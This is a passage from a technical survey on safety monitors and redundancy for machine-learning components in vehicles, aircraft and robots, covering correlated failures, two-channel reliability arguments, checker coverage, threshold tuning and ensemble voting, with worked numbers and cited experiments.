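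Real cases probably lie somewhere between. Suppose that 80% of pedestrians are easy to detect, with a 90% chance in each frame, and 20% are difficult, perhaps because they wear dark clothes in shadow, with a 40% chance. The average is still 80%. If the frames are independent for any one pedestrian, the majority gives these results:

| Frames in the vote | All errors independent | Easy and difficult pedestrians | Errors fully dependent |
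|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 85.7% | 80.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 85.3% | 80.0% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 83.5% | 80.0% |

In the mixed case, the benefit peaks at five frames and then shrinks, because a majority vote amplifies whichever answer is more likely. Easy pedestrians become almost certain to be detected, but the chance of detecting a difficult one falls from 40% with one frame to 32% with five and 17% with 21. An average of 80% over all frames would not show this decline.

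A voting rule that requires only one positive frame in five finds 92% of the difficult pedestrians, but it also passes on more false reports. If the detector reports a nonexistent pedestrian in 1% of empty frames, independently in each frame, this rule passes on a false report in 4.9% of empty five-frame series, compared with about 0.001% for a majority vote.

### Why separately built models fail together

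The same effect appears when a system combines several models on one input. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) analyzed it for NASA, which was interested in running several versions of flight software in parallel. The paper considers the population of programs that different programmers might write to the same specification. The equivalent for neural networks is all the networks that a training process could produce from different random starting points.

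For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of this population that fails on x. This is a measure of how difficult the input is. If engineers pick two versions independently, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure probability of one version, and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. If the versions failed independently, only the first term would be present. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Two versions therefore fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams that built them never communicated.

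Suppose each version has a 0.1% error rate on 90% of inputs and a 20% error rate on the other 10%. The average error rate is 2.09%. Under independence, two versions would fail together on 0.0209², or about 0.044%, of inputs. The true figure is

0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.0040, or 0.40%

When the first version fails, there is a 96% chance that the input was difficult, so the second version's chance of failing rises from 2% to 19%, which is about nine times as high.

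These numbers also apply to a checker that is a second model of the same kind and rejects an output when it disagrees. For a yes-or-no decision, where two wrong answers are always the same, its coverage would be only 81%, although it is right on almost 98% of all inputs. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a checker's coverage, which depends on how it performs on the inputs that the main model gets wrong.

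Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on how difficulty varies, so they tried several made-up distributions. In one, a single version failed on one input in 5,000. A majority vote of five versions reduced failures about a hundredfold, while the independence formula predicted a reduction of more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 versions instead of the five predicted by the formula.

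A vote can also increase the risk of failure. If 60% of the versions fail on some input, a majority of three fails on it 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. Eckhardt and Lee thought it perhaps highly unlikely that such inputs would outweigh the rest. In perception, most networks might plausibly misread certain images, such as a sign half covered in snow, and only measurement can show how common those images are.

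Their result is an average over many possible pairs of versions. A particular pair may do better, and its two versions could even fail on entirely separate inputs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. A similar trade-off could arise if developers add the images that one network gets wrong to the training data of all the others.

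### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams build by different methods. An input can then be difficult for method A and easy for method B, so each method has its own difficulty function. The joint failure probability becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

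The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case the versions do better than independent ones would.

Suppose method A has the 20% error rate on one tenth of inputs, such as night scenes, and method B has it on a different tenth, such as scenes with many metal objects. Both have a 0.1% error rate on all other inputs. Each method still fails on 2.09% of inputs overall, but both fail on the same input only about 0.004% of the time. That is about a tenth of the rate if their failures were independent, and about a hundredth of the rate for two versions with the same weaknesses.

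This is the mathematical case for pairing a camera with a radar instead of a second camera. It depends on the two sensors finding different inputs difficult, and some inputs, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, may be difficult for every sensor on the car. Littlewood and Miller also showed that diverse decisions during development make diverse behaviour likely. For some systems that need only one working version, they derived the best way to distribute methods among the versions. For a two-out-of-three vote, they found no simple rule that avoided assumptions nobody could check in practice.

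The formula does not provide the covariance, which engineers need before they can claim any particular benefit. Estimating it directly requires observing enough joint failures, which are rare in a good system.

### A second channel that may be perfect

Engineers can avoid the covariance altogether for one kind of system. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) developed the idea from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody can plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler.

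Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. A demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one possible demand on which it would fail. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The system shuts down safely if A works or if B is perfect. It can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
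2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
3. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect, which is p_A × p_B.

The multiplication in the last step is valid because imperfection is a property of B as a whole. A difficult demand makes A more likely to fail but does not affect whether B contains a fault somewhere. If p_B were instead B's probability of failing on a demand, a difficult demand could raise both failure probabilities, and the calculation would again need a covariance term.

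In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and their estimates may be linked. If A fails in testing, they may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would make them less sure of B too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for causes that could defeat both channels at once:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates, given that no such common cause exists. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of which comes from C. If better engineering reduced P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴ each, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the bound would only fall to about 10⁻⁵. Once the product is well below C, further work on the separate channels barely improves the claim.

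A 2005 incident shows what C has to cover. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer generated correct commands but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer disregarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest the designers may have chosen this rule to avoid false alarms. They trace the incident to a flawed idea of what counted as a healthy fuel computer, which affected both the fuel computers and the warning logic.

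The model treats false alarms as a separate risk. A missed shutdown can happen only when there is a demand, so that risk is low if demands are rare, but an unnecessary shutdown can happen at any time. Adding a second channel that can stop the system therefore makes sense only if its false alarms do less harm than the missed shutdowns it prevents would have done.

### Can a learned checker claim possible perfection?

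Littlewood and Rushby extended the approach to systems in which a simple monitor checks a complex operational channel, and proposed using formal verification to support the claim about the monitor. Their proposal suits the conventional checkers in runtime assurance, but not a learned checker like the one in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), which takes the same inputs as the main model and predicts the safety risk of its output.

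Under Littlewood and Rushby's rules for evidence, a single failure during the final evaluation invalidates the claim of perfection, and the developers have to replace the whole channel. A learned checker with 95% coverage in testing has already missed one error in twenty, so its p_B is 1 and the bound is p_A, the same as with no checker. The checker may still prevent many accidents, but engineers have to support that claim in another way.

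Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, reach a similar conclusion about learned models in general. They think a possibly perfect model seems unlikely in a real application because failures are so easy to find. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, replace perfection with the weaker standard of "quasi-perfection", but this does not help much because it still means a failure probability so small that it is practically equivalent to perfection.

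Conventional checkers do not automatically qualify as perfect either. A perfect checker never lets through the failure that the whole arrangement exists to prevent. The filter for illegal speed limits may be perfect at preventing the system from acting on an illegal limit, but it is imperfect at preventing driving too fast, because it lets through a 30 misread as a 60. A claim of perfection is most plausible for a checker of a narrow property that simple sensors can establish, which is also where the engineering analysis put the strongest guards.

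### Retraining changes what a checker is worth

Without perfection, the safety argument has to rely on measured coverage, which depends on the component as well as the checker. In the example with 360 errors an hour, suppose retraining halves the errors but removes only ones the checker was already catching. The detector now makes 180 errors an hour, of which the checker catches 162 and misses 18, the same number as before. Coverage has dropped from 95% to 90%. An engineer who assumed it was still 95% would expect only nine errors an hour to get through.

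Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a driving simulator. A single neural network handled the whole task from perception to control. The checker was a conventional program that used lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. They saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. They ran each drive first without the checker and, if the car crashed, replayed it with emergency braking enabled for the last two seconds before the collision. In their study, coverage is the share of crashes that the checker prevented.

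In default traffic, training between the second and fifth stages cut the network's own crash rate from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre. But the checker's coverage fell from 76% to 57%, so the crash rate with the checker rose from 0.120 to 0.125. Coverage of about 59% would have kept that rate unchanged. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the checker, but 18% more often when both used it. An engineer who reused the second version's coverage for the fifth would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions.

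These cars were far worse than any a manufacturer would put on the road, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result only as proof that the effect can occur. They also set up the simulation so that the checker's braking could not cause a crash, and the checker made every version safer than it was alone. Still, the finding limits how freely developers can retrain a component inside a runtime assurance wrapper. If the safety argument uses a coverage figure measured with the old component, they have to measure it again with the new one. Terrosi and colleagues call for assessing the component and its checker together after every change.

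### Putting a checker into a quantified safety target

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) turns a safety target for the whole system into a limit for a learned component, partly by using fault trees, which trace how failures of parts combine into a failure of the system. For a classifier, the limit applies to the probability of misclassifying a random input, with inputs distributed as they are in actual use.

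*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how a checker can help meet such a limit. The example is a stop-sign detector for public streets in Germany. The probability that it misses a sign without giving a warning must be below 0.002, with 99.99% confidence in the statistics behind this claim. Without a checker, developers could show this by testing the detector on 100,000 representative images of stop signs and finding fewer than 149 misses. A rate of 0.002 would be 200 misses, but the threshold is lower because of the required confidence.

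They then allow for use outside the intended conditions, for instance after the car crosses into France, and assume that the detector always fails there. Let t be the miss rate that testing supports, o the probability of such use, d the checker's coverage of misses and g the probability of detecting that the car is outside its intended conditions. The target is met if

t × (1 − o) × (1 − d) + o × (1 − g) ≤ 0.002

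(Kläs and colleagues write 1 − o − d in place of the first two brackets, which makes no difference at this precision.) Their illustrative numbers change the permitted miss rate as follows:

| Added to the argument | Highest permitted t |
|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.0020 |
| Use outside the intended conditions, o = 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| A checker with credited coverage d = 0.30 | 0.0021 |
| A satellite position check, g = 0.495 | 0.0025 |
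| Wrong labels on 0.1% of test images | 0.0015 |

The checker's credit is lower than its measured performance because there are so few misses to count. In the example, it catches 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, but developers can claim only about 30% at the required confidence. The fewer misses a detector makes, the more test images developers need to establish what share of them its checker catches.

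Mislabelled images cancel what the checker and the position check add after the allowance for out-of-scope use. Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a miss. This is pessimistic, but images that are hard for people to label are often hard for networks too. They also list correlation within the data as a threat to the statistics. If the 100,000 images show only 1,000 different signs, they provide much less evidence than the calculation assumes, for the same reason that extra frames may add little to a vote.

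Kläs and colleagues recommend detectors of out-of-distribution inputs but consider it questionable to give them numerical credit. Developers can measure how often such a detector raises false alarms on normal images, but they cannot measure what share of out-of-distribution inputs it catches in the same way, because nobody has a representative sample of everything a car might meet outside its intended conditions. The position check can be given numerical credit because it addresses a specific problem. Engineers can use fleet data to determine how often cars leave Germany, and they can estimate how reliably satellite positioning detects it.

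## Experiments on validity checkers

The previous section used assumed values for coverage and false-alarm rates. Researchers measure them by running a trained model on labelled data, noting which outputs are wrong, and counting how many wrong and how many correct outputs a checker rejects. The results depend as much on the rejection threshold and the choice of test data as on the checker.

### How checkers work

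The simplest checkers compare measurements with fixed limits. In tests on runway detection, Dario and colleagues used a checker that compared an aircraft's position and attitude with permitted ranges. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and could not be rolled more than 10 degrees to either side. If any value was out of range, the checker rejected the image before the detector processed it.

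Other simple checks look for faulty sensor data. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) measured the contrast of each camera image, because fog and blur both reduce it. Some faults are harder to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that uses Fahrenheit. A temperature of 20 is plausible on both scales, so a range check would accept it.

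An out-of-distribution score measures how different an input is from the training data. Dario and colleagues measured four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They then fitted a statistical distribution to each property. Their checker rejected a new image if any of its four values was more extreme than those of nearly all the training images.

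Many scores instead use features, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an image. One method measures how far a new image's features are from the average for each class, allowing for how much that class normally varies. Another, called Outside-the-Box, finds the smallest box that contains the features of all training images in a class. Suppose that for every training image of a 30 sign, the first feature is between 2 and 5 and the second is between 0 and 1. If the network labels a new image as a 30 sign but the image's features are 6 and 0.5, they are outside the box, so the checker rejects the image.

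Checkers can also use the model's own confidence. A classifier usually produces a probability for each class, and the checker rejects the output if the highest probability is too low. If a network gives a speed limit sign a 55% chance of being a 30 and a 40% chance of being an 80, a checker with a threshold of 80% rejects the reading.

An ensemble checker compares the outputs of several models. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes one for automated cars that considers only objects inside a safety zone around the vehicle. A majority of independent perception models must confirm each object before the car's sensor fusion uses it. If the models disagree by more than the tolerances from the hazard analysis, the checker raises a warning. The warning is essential because a majority rule alone would discard a real pedestrian that only one model had detected.

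Some checks compare successive frames to find implausible changes, such as the vanishing pedestrian described earlier. Guerin and colleagues included a check for boxes that suddenly appear in front of the car, because these may be false detections. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van also makes a box appear suddenly. Braking in response to the check protects the pedestrian, but deleting the box would hide the pedestrian from the planner.

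Finally, a checker can apply rules to the output, such as requiring a speed limit to be on the list of legal limits described earlier. For an object detector, the rules may cover the position and shape of each box. A box labelled "pedestrian" that is ten times as wide as it is tall is almost certainly an error.

### Setting the threshold

Most of these methods produce a score, and engineers have to decide which scores lead to rejection. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*:

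1. Run the model on labelled data held back from training, and record the checker's score for each output.
2. Sort the outputs by score.
3. For every possible threshold, calculate how well it would separate wrong outputs from correct ones.
4. Choose the threshold with the best result.

The third step needs a measure that balances coverage against false alarms. One option is the g-mean, the square root of the product of coverage and the share of correct outputs accepted. Another is F1, which combines coverage with the share of rejected outputs that were wrong. Dang and colleagues calculated F1 after repeating examples of whichever kind of output was scarcer, so that there were roughly as many wrong outputs as correct ones.

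Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 held-out images right and 100 wrong. These invented figures show what might happen as engineers raise the confidence it needs:

| Confidence threshold | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | g-mean | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30 | 9 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 72 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 80 | 180 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 90 | 288 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
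| 0.99 | 97 | 450 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Choosing the threshold by g-mean gives 0.90, and choosing it by balanced F1 gives 0.95. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 stops ten more errors but causes 108 more false alarms. Dang and colleagues also found in their experiments that balanced F1 produced stricter checkers, while the g-mean produced fewer false alarms.

Without the balancing, F1 led to a threshold that rejected every evaluation image in 116 of 864 experiments. If most of the tuning examples are errors, a checker that rejects everything has perfect coverage and few false alarms, so it gets a high F1.

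The main experiment tested whether a threshold still works against threats missing from the data used to tune it. Dang and colleagues combined three collections of small images, two networks and four scoring methods to make 24 checkers. They exposed each one to nine threats: three sets of images from unfamiliar classes, three alterations such as blur, and three adversarial attacks, which change an image deliberately to cause an error. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included examples of the threat the checker would later face, and significantly worse when it didn't. Adding the other eight threats to the tuning data did not fix this, apparently because such varied images spread the scores too widely. For unknown threats, the best option was to tune on ordinary data alone, using the g-mean.

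Many papers report the AUROC, which is the probability that a checker gives a randomly chosen bad case a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. A high AUROC means that a good threshold probably exists, but engineers may not be able to find it before they have seen the threat.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

For years, many researchers tested checkers on whether they could separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued that this was the wrong test because a checker's purpose is to reject wrong outputs. They asked how many errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. They had added the unfamiliar images to the test data themselves, so they knew which ones to flag and could simulate such a detector.

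Even this perfect detector missed errors. In the 18 tests with new classes of object, its median coverage was below 93%, so in most cases it missed more than 7% of the errors. Coverage was lower still for altered images and adversarial attacks. The errors it missed were on ordinary-looking images.

The 93% figure also depends on the share of test images that are unfamiliar. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 8% of familiar images and on every image from a new class. If half of 20,000 test images are from new classes, it makes 10,000 errors on those and 800 on familiar images, and a perfect novelty detector catches 92.6% of all errors. If only 1% of 10,000 test images are from new classes, it makes 100 errors on those and 792 on familiar images, and the same detector catches 11%. When images from new classes are rare, detecting them does little to reduce the total number of errors.

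Novelty detection also causes false alarms. When Guérin and colleagues moderately brightened a set of test images, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected every brightened image would have discarded about four correct outputs for each error it stopped.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real checkers across 54 combinations of data and network. The ranking depended on whether the checkers were judged on catching the network's errors or on detecting novelty. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, but this did not show in the novelty tests. The team also improved a simple version of Outside-the-Box by leaving out training images that the network had misclassified, since these stretch the boxes. The average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were justified barely changed.

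*OODBench* (2026) describes a shift in research from detecting new categories towards detecting failures. In 2026 Dario, Guérin and colleagues scored three checkers on how well they identified the runway detector's errors. The checkers used the position ranges, the four image properties and a box around the network's features. The team trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 others, which showed 79 runways that were not in the training data. They counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, reported a nonexistent one or drew a box with an IoU below 0.7.

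The first two columns of figures below are shares of all test images. The last follows from them by arithmetic.

| Checks used | Wrong and accepted | Correct but rejected | Share of accepted images that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position ranges | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network features | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

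Together the checks stopped about half of the errors, and each found errors that the others missed. But they rejected 41% of all images, and the detector was wrong on only about a quarter of those. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have let through errors on 12.0% of all images, compared with 10.5% for the three checkers. The position check also keeps the detector from operating where its developers make no claims about it, but it was barely better than chance at finding errors.

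Dario and colleagues also added blur, fog, noise and other corruptions to the images. With the mildest noise, the detector was still right on 68% of images, but the image-property check rejected nearly all of them. With the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of images and the feature check caught only about 6% of those errors. The feature check relied on the internal values of a network that the noise had also disrupted. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out obviously abnormal images first and using the feature check on the rest. They consider frequent rejections of such images acceptable because the corruptions are rare in practice.

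### Fail-controlled classifiers

Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, compared a wider range of designs. A fail-controlled classifier can give a correct output, give a wrong one or reject the input. Suppose the original classifier is correct on a fraction α of inputs and wrong on a fraction ε. Adding a checker divides each of these in two:

α = α_w + φ_c

ε = ε_w + φ_m

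α_w and ε_w are the correct and wrong outputs that the checker accepts, φ_c is the false alarms, and φ_m is the errors it rejects. Coverage is φ_m / ε, and the share of rejections that are justified is φ_m / (φ_c + φ_m). A good design needs both to be high.

The paper describes nine designs:

- A self-checking classifier calculates a measure of trust as part of its normal operation.
- A watchdog timer rejects an output that takes an unusually long or short time to produce.
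- An input processor checks the input before the classifier uses it.
- An output processor checks the classifier's probabilities.
- A safety wrapper can check the input, the output and the classifier's internal behaviour.
- Recovery blocks run several guarded classifiers in turn until one gives an output it does not reject.
- Voting runs them in parallel and accepts an answer if enough of them agree.
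- Weighted voting gives some members more influence.
- Stacking trains another classifier to combine the members' outputs and trust scores.

Khokhar and colleagues tested all of these except the self-checking classifier and the watchdog timer. Common machine-learning libraries don't provide self-checking, and a timer's results depend on the computer it runs on.

Three of the datasets were tables of measurements, from which the classifier had to detect network intrusions, leaks on a metro train and software service errors. To simulate unknown inputs, Khokhar and colleagues removed some kinds of attack or fault from the training data but kept them in the test data, where they made up 20%, 12% and 8% of inputs respectively. The other three datasets contained photographs of flowers, faces and food. About a fifth of the test images were unknown inputs, made by rotating images, changing colours,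 adding noise, generating new images or using an adversarial attack.

For the tables, they used five ordinary classifiers and two further models as input checkers. The output processor rejected any answer with a confidence below 0.8, and the safety wrapper rejected an input if either the input check or the output check did. These are the results for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, with the better of the two input checkers:

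| Data and original error rate | Design | Errors left | Inputs rejected | Coverage | Rejections justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions, 12.3% | Input processor | 2.6% | 22.2% | 79% | 44% |
| | Output processor | 12.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 30% |
| | Safety wrapper | 2.5% | 22.3% | 79% | 44% |
| Train leaks, 12.6% | Input processor | under 0.1% | 12.6% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| | Output processor | 12.6% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 7% |
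| | Safety wrapper | under 0.1% | 12.6% | 99.8% | 99% |
| Service errors, 6.2% | Input processor | 1.8% | 6.6% | 70% | 66% |
| | Output processor | 5.6% | 2.9% | 10% | 21% |
| | Safety wrapper | 1.4% | 9.2% | 78% | 52% |

The result on the train data was near-perfect because the unfamiliar inputs were almost the same as the inputs the random forest got wrong, and novelty detection works best in that case. The unknown oil leaks made up about 12% of the test data. The random forest was wrong on 12.6%, and the input processor rejected 12.6%, including all the unknown cases.

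On the intrusion data, the input processor rejected 22.2% of inputs whichever classifier it was protecting, because it never used the classifier's output. With the random forest, 44% of those rejections were justified, compared with only 7% for naive Bayes, a simpler classifier that made different errors. The error rate with naive Bayes fell only from 26.9% to 25.3%.

The output processor was just as sensitive to the choice of classifier. It never rejected anything from a single decision tree, which always reported complete confidence. With logistic regression on the intrusion data, it cut errors from 24.5% to 1.7% but rejected 62% of inputs. Khokhar and colleagues chose the 0.8 threshold after looking at the results, so these figures may somewhat overstate the processor's performance. They concluded that each classifier needs its own calibration.

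The input processor was the weaker design on images. Averaged over the three image datasets, with the neural network DenseNet as the classifier, it rejected 3.2% of images and accepted 18.1% with a wrong label. The output processor rejected 32.7% and accepted 5.1% with a wrong label. The input processor accepted 78.7% of all images with a correct label, but the output processor accepted only 62.2%, so at least half of the output processor's rejections were false alarms. The highest coverage that Khokhar and colleagues highlight for images was almost 90%, from safety wrappers around another network on the face data.

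They then built ensembles from these guarded classifiers. To choose the members, they measured how often each pair disagreed, how often both were wrong, and how often both rejected the same input. On the tables, two of the better members had average error rates of 1.6% and 2.7%, and they were both wrong on the same input about 1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than 0.1% of the time.

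Khokhar and colleagues tested two versions of recovery blocks, both starting with the strictest members and moving towards more lenient ones. The longer version ended with a member that rarely or never rejected anything. They also measured how often each design rejected the unknown inputs:

| Design | Intrusions | Service errors | Train leaks | Faces | Flowers | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
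| Input processor | 83% | 82% | 100% | 99% | 83% | 86% |
| Output processor | 0% | 4% | 0% | 90% | 32% | 26% |
| Safety wrapper | 78% | 50% | 98% | 100% | 87% | 89% |
| Recovery blocks, shorter | 73% | 48% | 98% | 82% | 19% | 12% |
| Recovery blocks, longer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82% | 17% | 11% |
| Voting | 83% | 82% | 100% | 90% | 37% | 25% |
| Weighted voting | 78% | 49% | 98% | 100% | 80% | 86% |
| Stacking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 22% | 20% |

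The input processor's image figures are hard to reconcile with its overall results. If a fifth of the images were unknown and the processor rejected about 89% of those, it would have rejected at least 18% of all images, not 3.2%.

Khokhar and colleagues recommend the input processor for systems that can tolerate more missing outputs, and recovery blocks where accuracy matters most. The input processor stops many errors on unknown inputs but also rejects inputs that the classifier would have handled correctly. Recovery blocks keep more correct outputs because when one member rejects an input, it passes to the next. On the tables, recovery blocks gave about as many correct answers as the unguarded random forest.

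Accuracy here means the number of correct outputs, which is not the same as safety. Voting left the fewest wrong outputs on both tables and images. The longer recovery blocks achieved their accuracy on the tables by answering every input, including the unknown ones. Stacking gave more correct answers than the unguarded random forest on the tables, because the final classifier learned that a rejection by the other members usually indicated a problem. This only works when there are two possible answers, since a sign that is not a 30 could be any of a dozen others.

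### Checkers that watch over time

Recent work on robots evaluates a checker over a whole task. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) defines the detection time as the first moment the checker's score exceeds its threshold, and counts any alarm in a successful run as a false alarm. This standard is demanding because a checker with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step will interrupt 26% of successful runs that last 300 steps.

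A checker can raise fewer false alarms if it requires two warning signs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a score for how unfamiliar the camera observations are with one for how uncertain the robot's planned actions are. When the checker raised an alarm only if both scores were too high, it still predicted 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than when either score was enough. Where a failure could endanger people, the paper recommends raising an alarm if either score is too high, because this detects more failures and detects them sooner.

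Other checkers monitor robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which produce movements from camera images and instructions written in ordinary language. *SAFE* (2025) trains a failure detector on the model's internal values, using runs that people have labelled only as successes or failures. It sets the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out runs to limit the rate of false alarms. The limit is reliable only if later runs resemble the held-out ones. After an alarm, the robot abandons the task or a person takes over.

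*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a checker called Sentinel that needs only examples of successful runs and a description of the task. One part compares the actions the robot plans at successive moments, since plans that keep changing suggest erratic behaviour. This part cannot detect a robot that consistently does the wrong thing, such as standing still, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the task is progressing.

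Most of these methods evaluate what has already happened. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a model that predicts the consequences of a proposed action before the robot carries it out. The paper reports a good balance between accuracy and early warning, in simulation and on real robots.

*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats the problem as detecting a change in prediction errors. Its checker compares the predicted movements of other road users with what they actually do. After each comparison, it calculates how much more likely the error would be in an unfamiliar situation than in a familiar one. It adds up this evidence and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold, so a single bad prediction need not trigger an alarm, but a run of them will. The paper measures the delay before detection and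 the average time between false alarms, which are more useful to a designer than a score per frame. However, calculating the evidence exactly requires knowing what errors look like in unfamiliar situations, which engineers often don't know.

Results also vary with the kind of change in the data. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) reports that its method detected new cities and weather conditions well on one driving dataset, but that the pattern differed on others. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods for a related task, predicting a model's accuracy on a whole unfamiliar dataset, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. The methods worked on some changes, such as artificial corruptions, but not on every complex real-world change. Many checker tests simulate novelty by adding noise or removing a class from the training data, so their results may not hold for real-world changes.

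### Errors per image and accidents per journey

Even an accurate score per image may be a poor predictor of accidents. Guerin and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a simulated car and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. Their checker combined the contrast check with the check for boxes that appear suddenly, and any alarm made the car stop. They ran the scene 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, sun glare and missing pixels.

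The checker did well at catching errors on individual images. The detector was wrong on 24.7% of images, and the checker caught about three quarters of these errors while wrongly rejecting 6.5% of all images. It did much less well when judged by how the car drove. Without the checker, about 15% of the runs ended in a collision. The checker prevented only half of these collisions and reduced the time the car spent driving by 80%.

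The difference arises because the simulated car stopped at the first alarm and stayed stopped, so one false alarm early in a run eliminated all the remaining driving time. A real car could set off again, so the 80% figure overstates the driving time that would be lost with a better fallback. The safety result is based on only about eight collisions. The simulated car also stops instantly, which makes the checker look better than it would on a real road.

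A second test involved a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. One model suggests landing areas, and the checker examines each in a sharper image and rejects any that contain a road or building. The checker removed about 80% of the hazard when Guerin and colleagues scored individual areas, but only about a third when they scored the place where the drone finally landed. If the checker rejects every area, the drone stops its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is, so wrongly rejecting a safe area can also create danger.

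*RESCUE* (2026) applies the same reasoning to robots. It returns a robot to saved points in a task, tests whether an intervention there can still lead to success, and compares interventions by the cost of completing the task.

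## Experiments on aggregators and the independence of models

An aggregator's value depends on how often its models are wrong on the same input. Researchers can use probability theory to calculate how these shared errors affect a vote, but they need experiments to find out how common the errors are. They have run such experiments since the 1980s, first on conventional programs and later on learned models.

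### How aggregators combine outputs

Unlike a majority vote, a weighted vote can count some models more than others. If three models have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the two weaker ones can still outvote the strongest. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 they can't, so running the strongest model alone would give the same result.

Most classifiers also produce a probability for each label, and an aggregator can average these probabilities instead of counting labels. Suppose two models give a sign a 55% chance of being a 30 and a 45% chance of being a 60, while a third gives 5% and 95%. A majority vote returns 30, but averaging returns 60 because the average probability of a 60 is about 62%. Averaging helps if the third model's confidence is justified and does harm if the model is overconfident. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) combines averaging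 with weights based on a measure of safety. This combination was much more robust to adversarial attack than single models were.

For numerical outputs, one extreme value can shift an average a lot. The average of 10, 11 and 60 metres is 27 metres, while the median, or middle value, is 11 metres. Averaging also fails when two answers are good but the values between them are not. If one planner steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, following the average of the two would take the vehicle into the obstacle.

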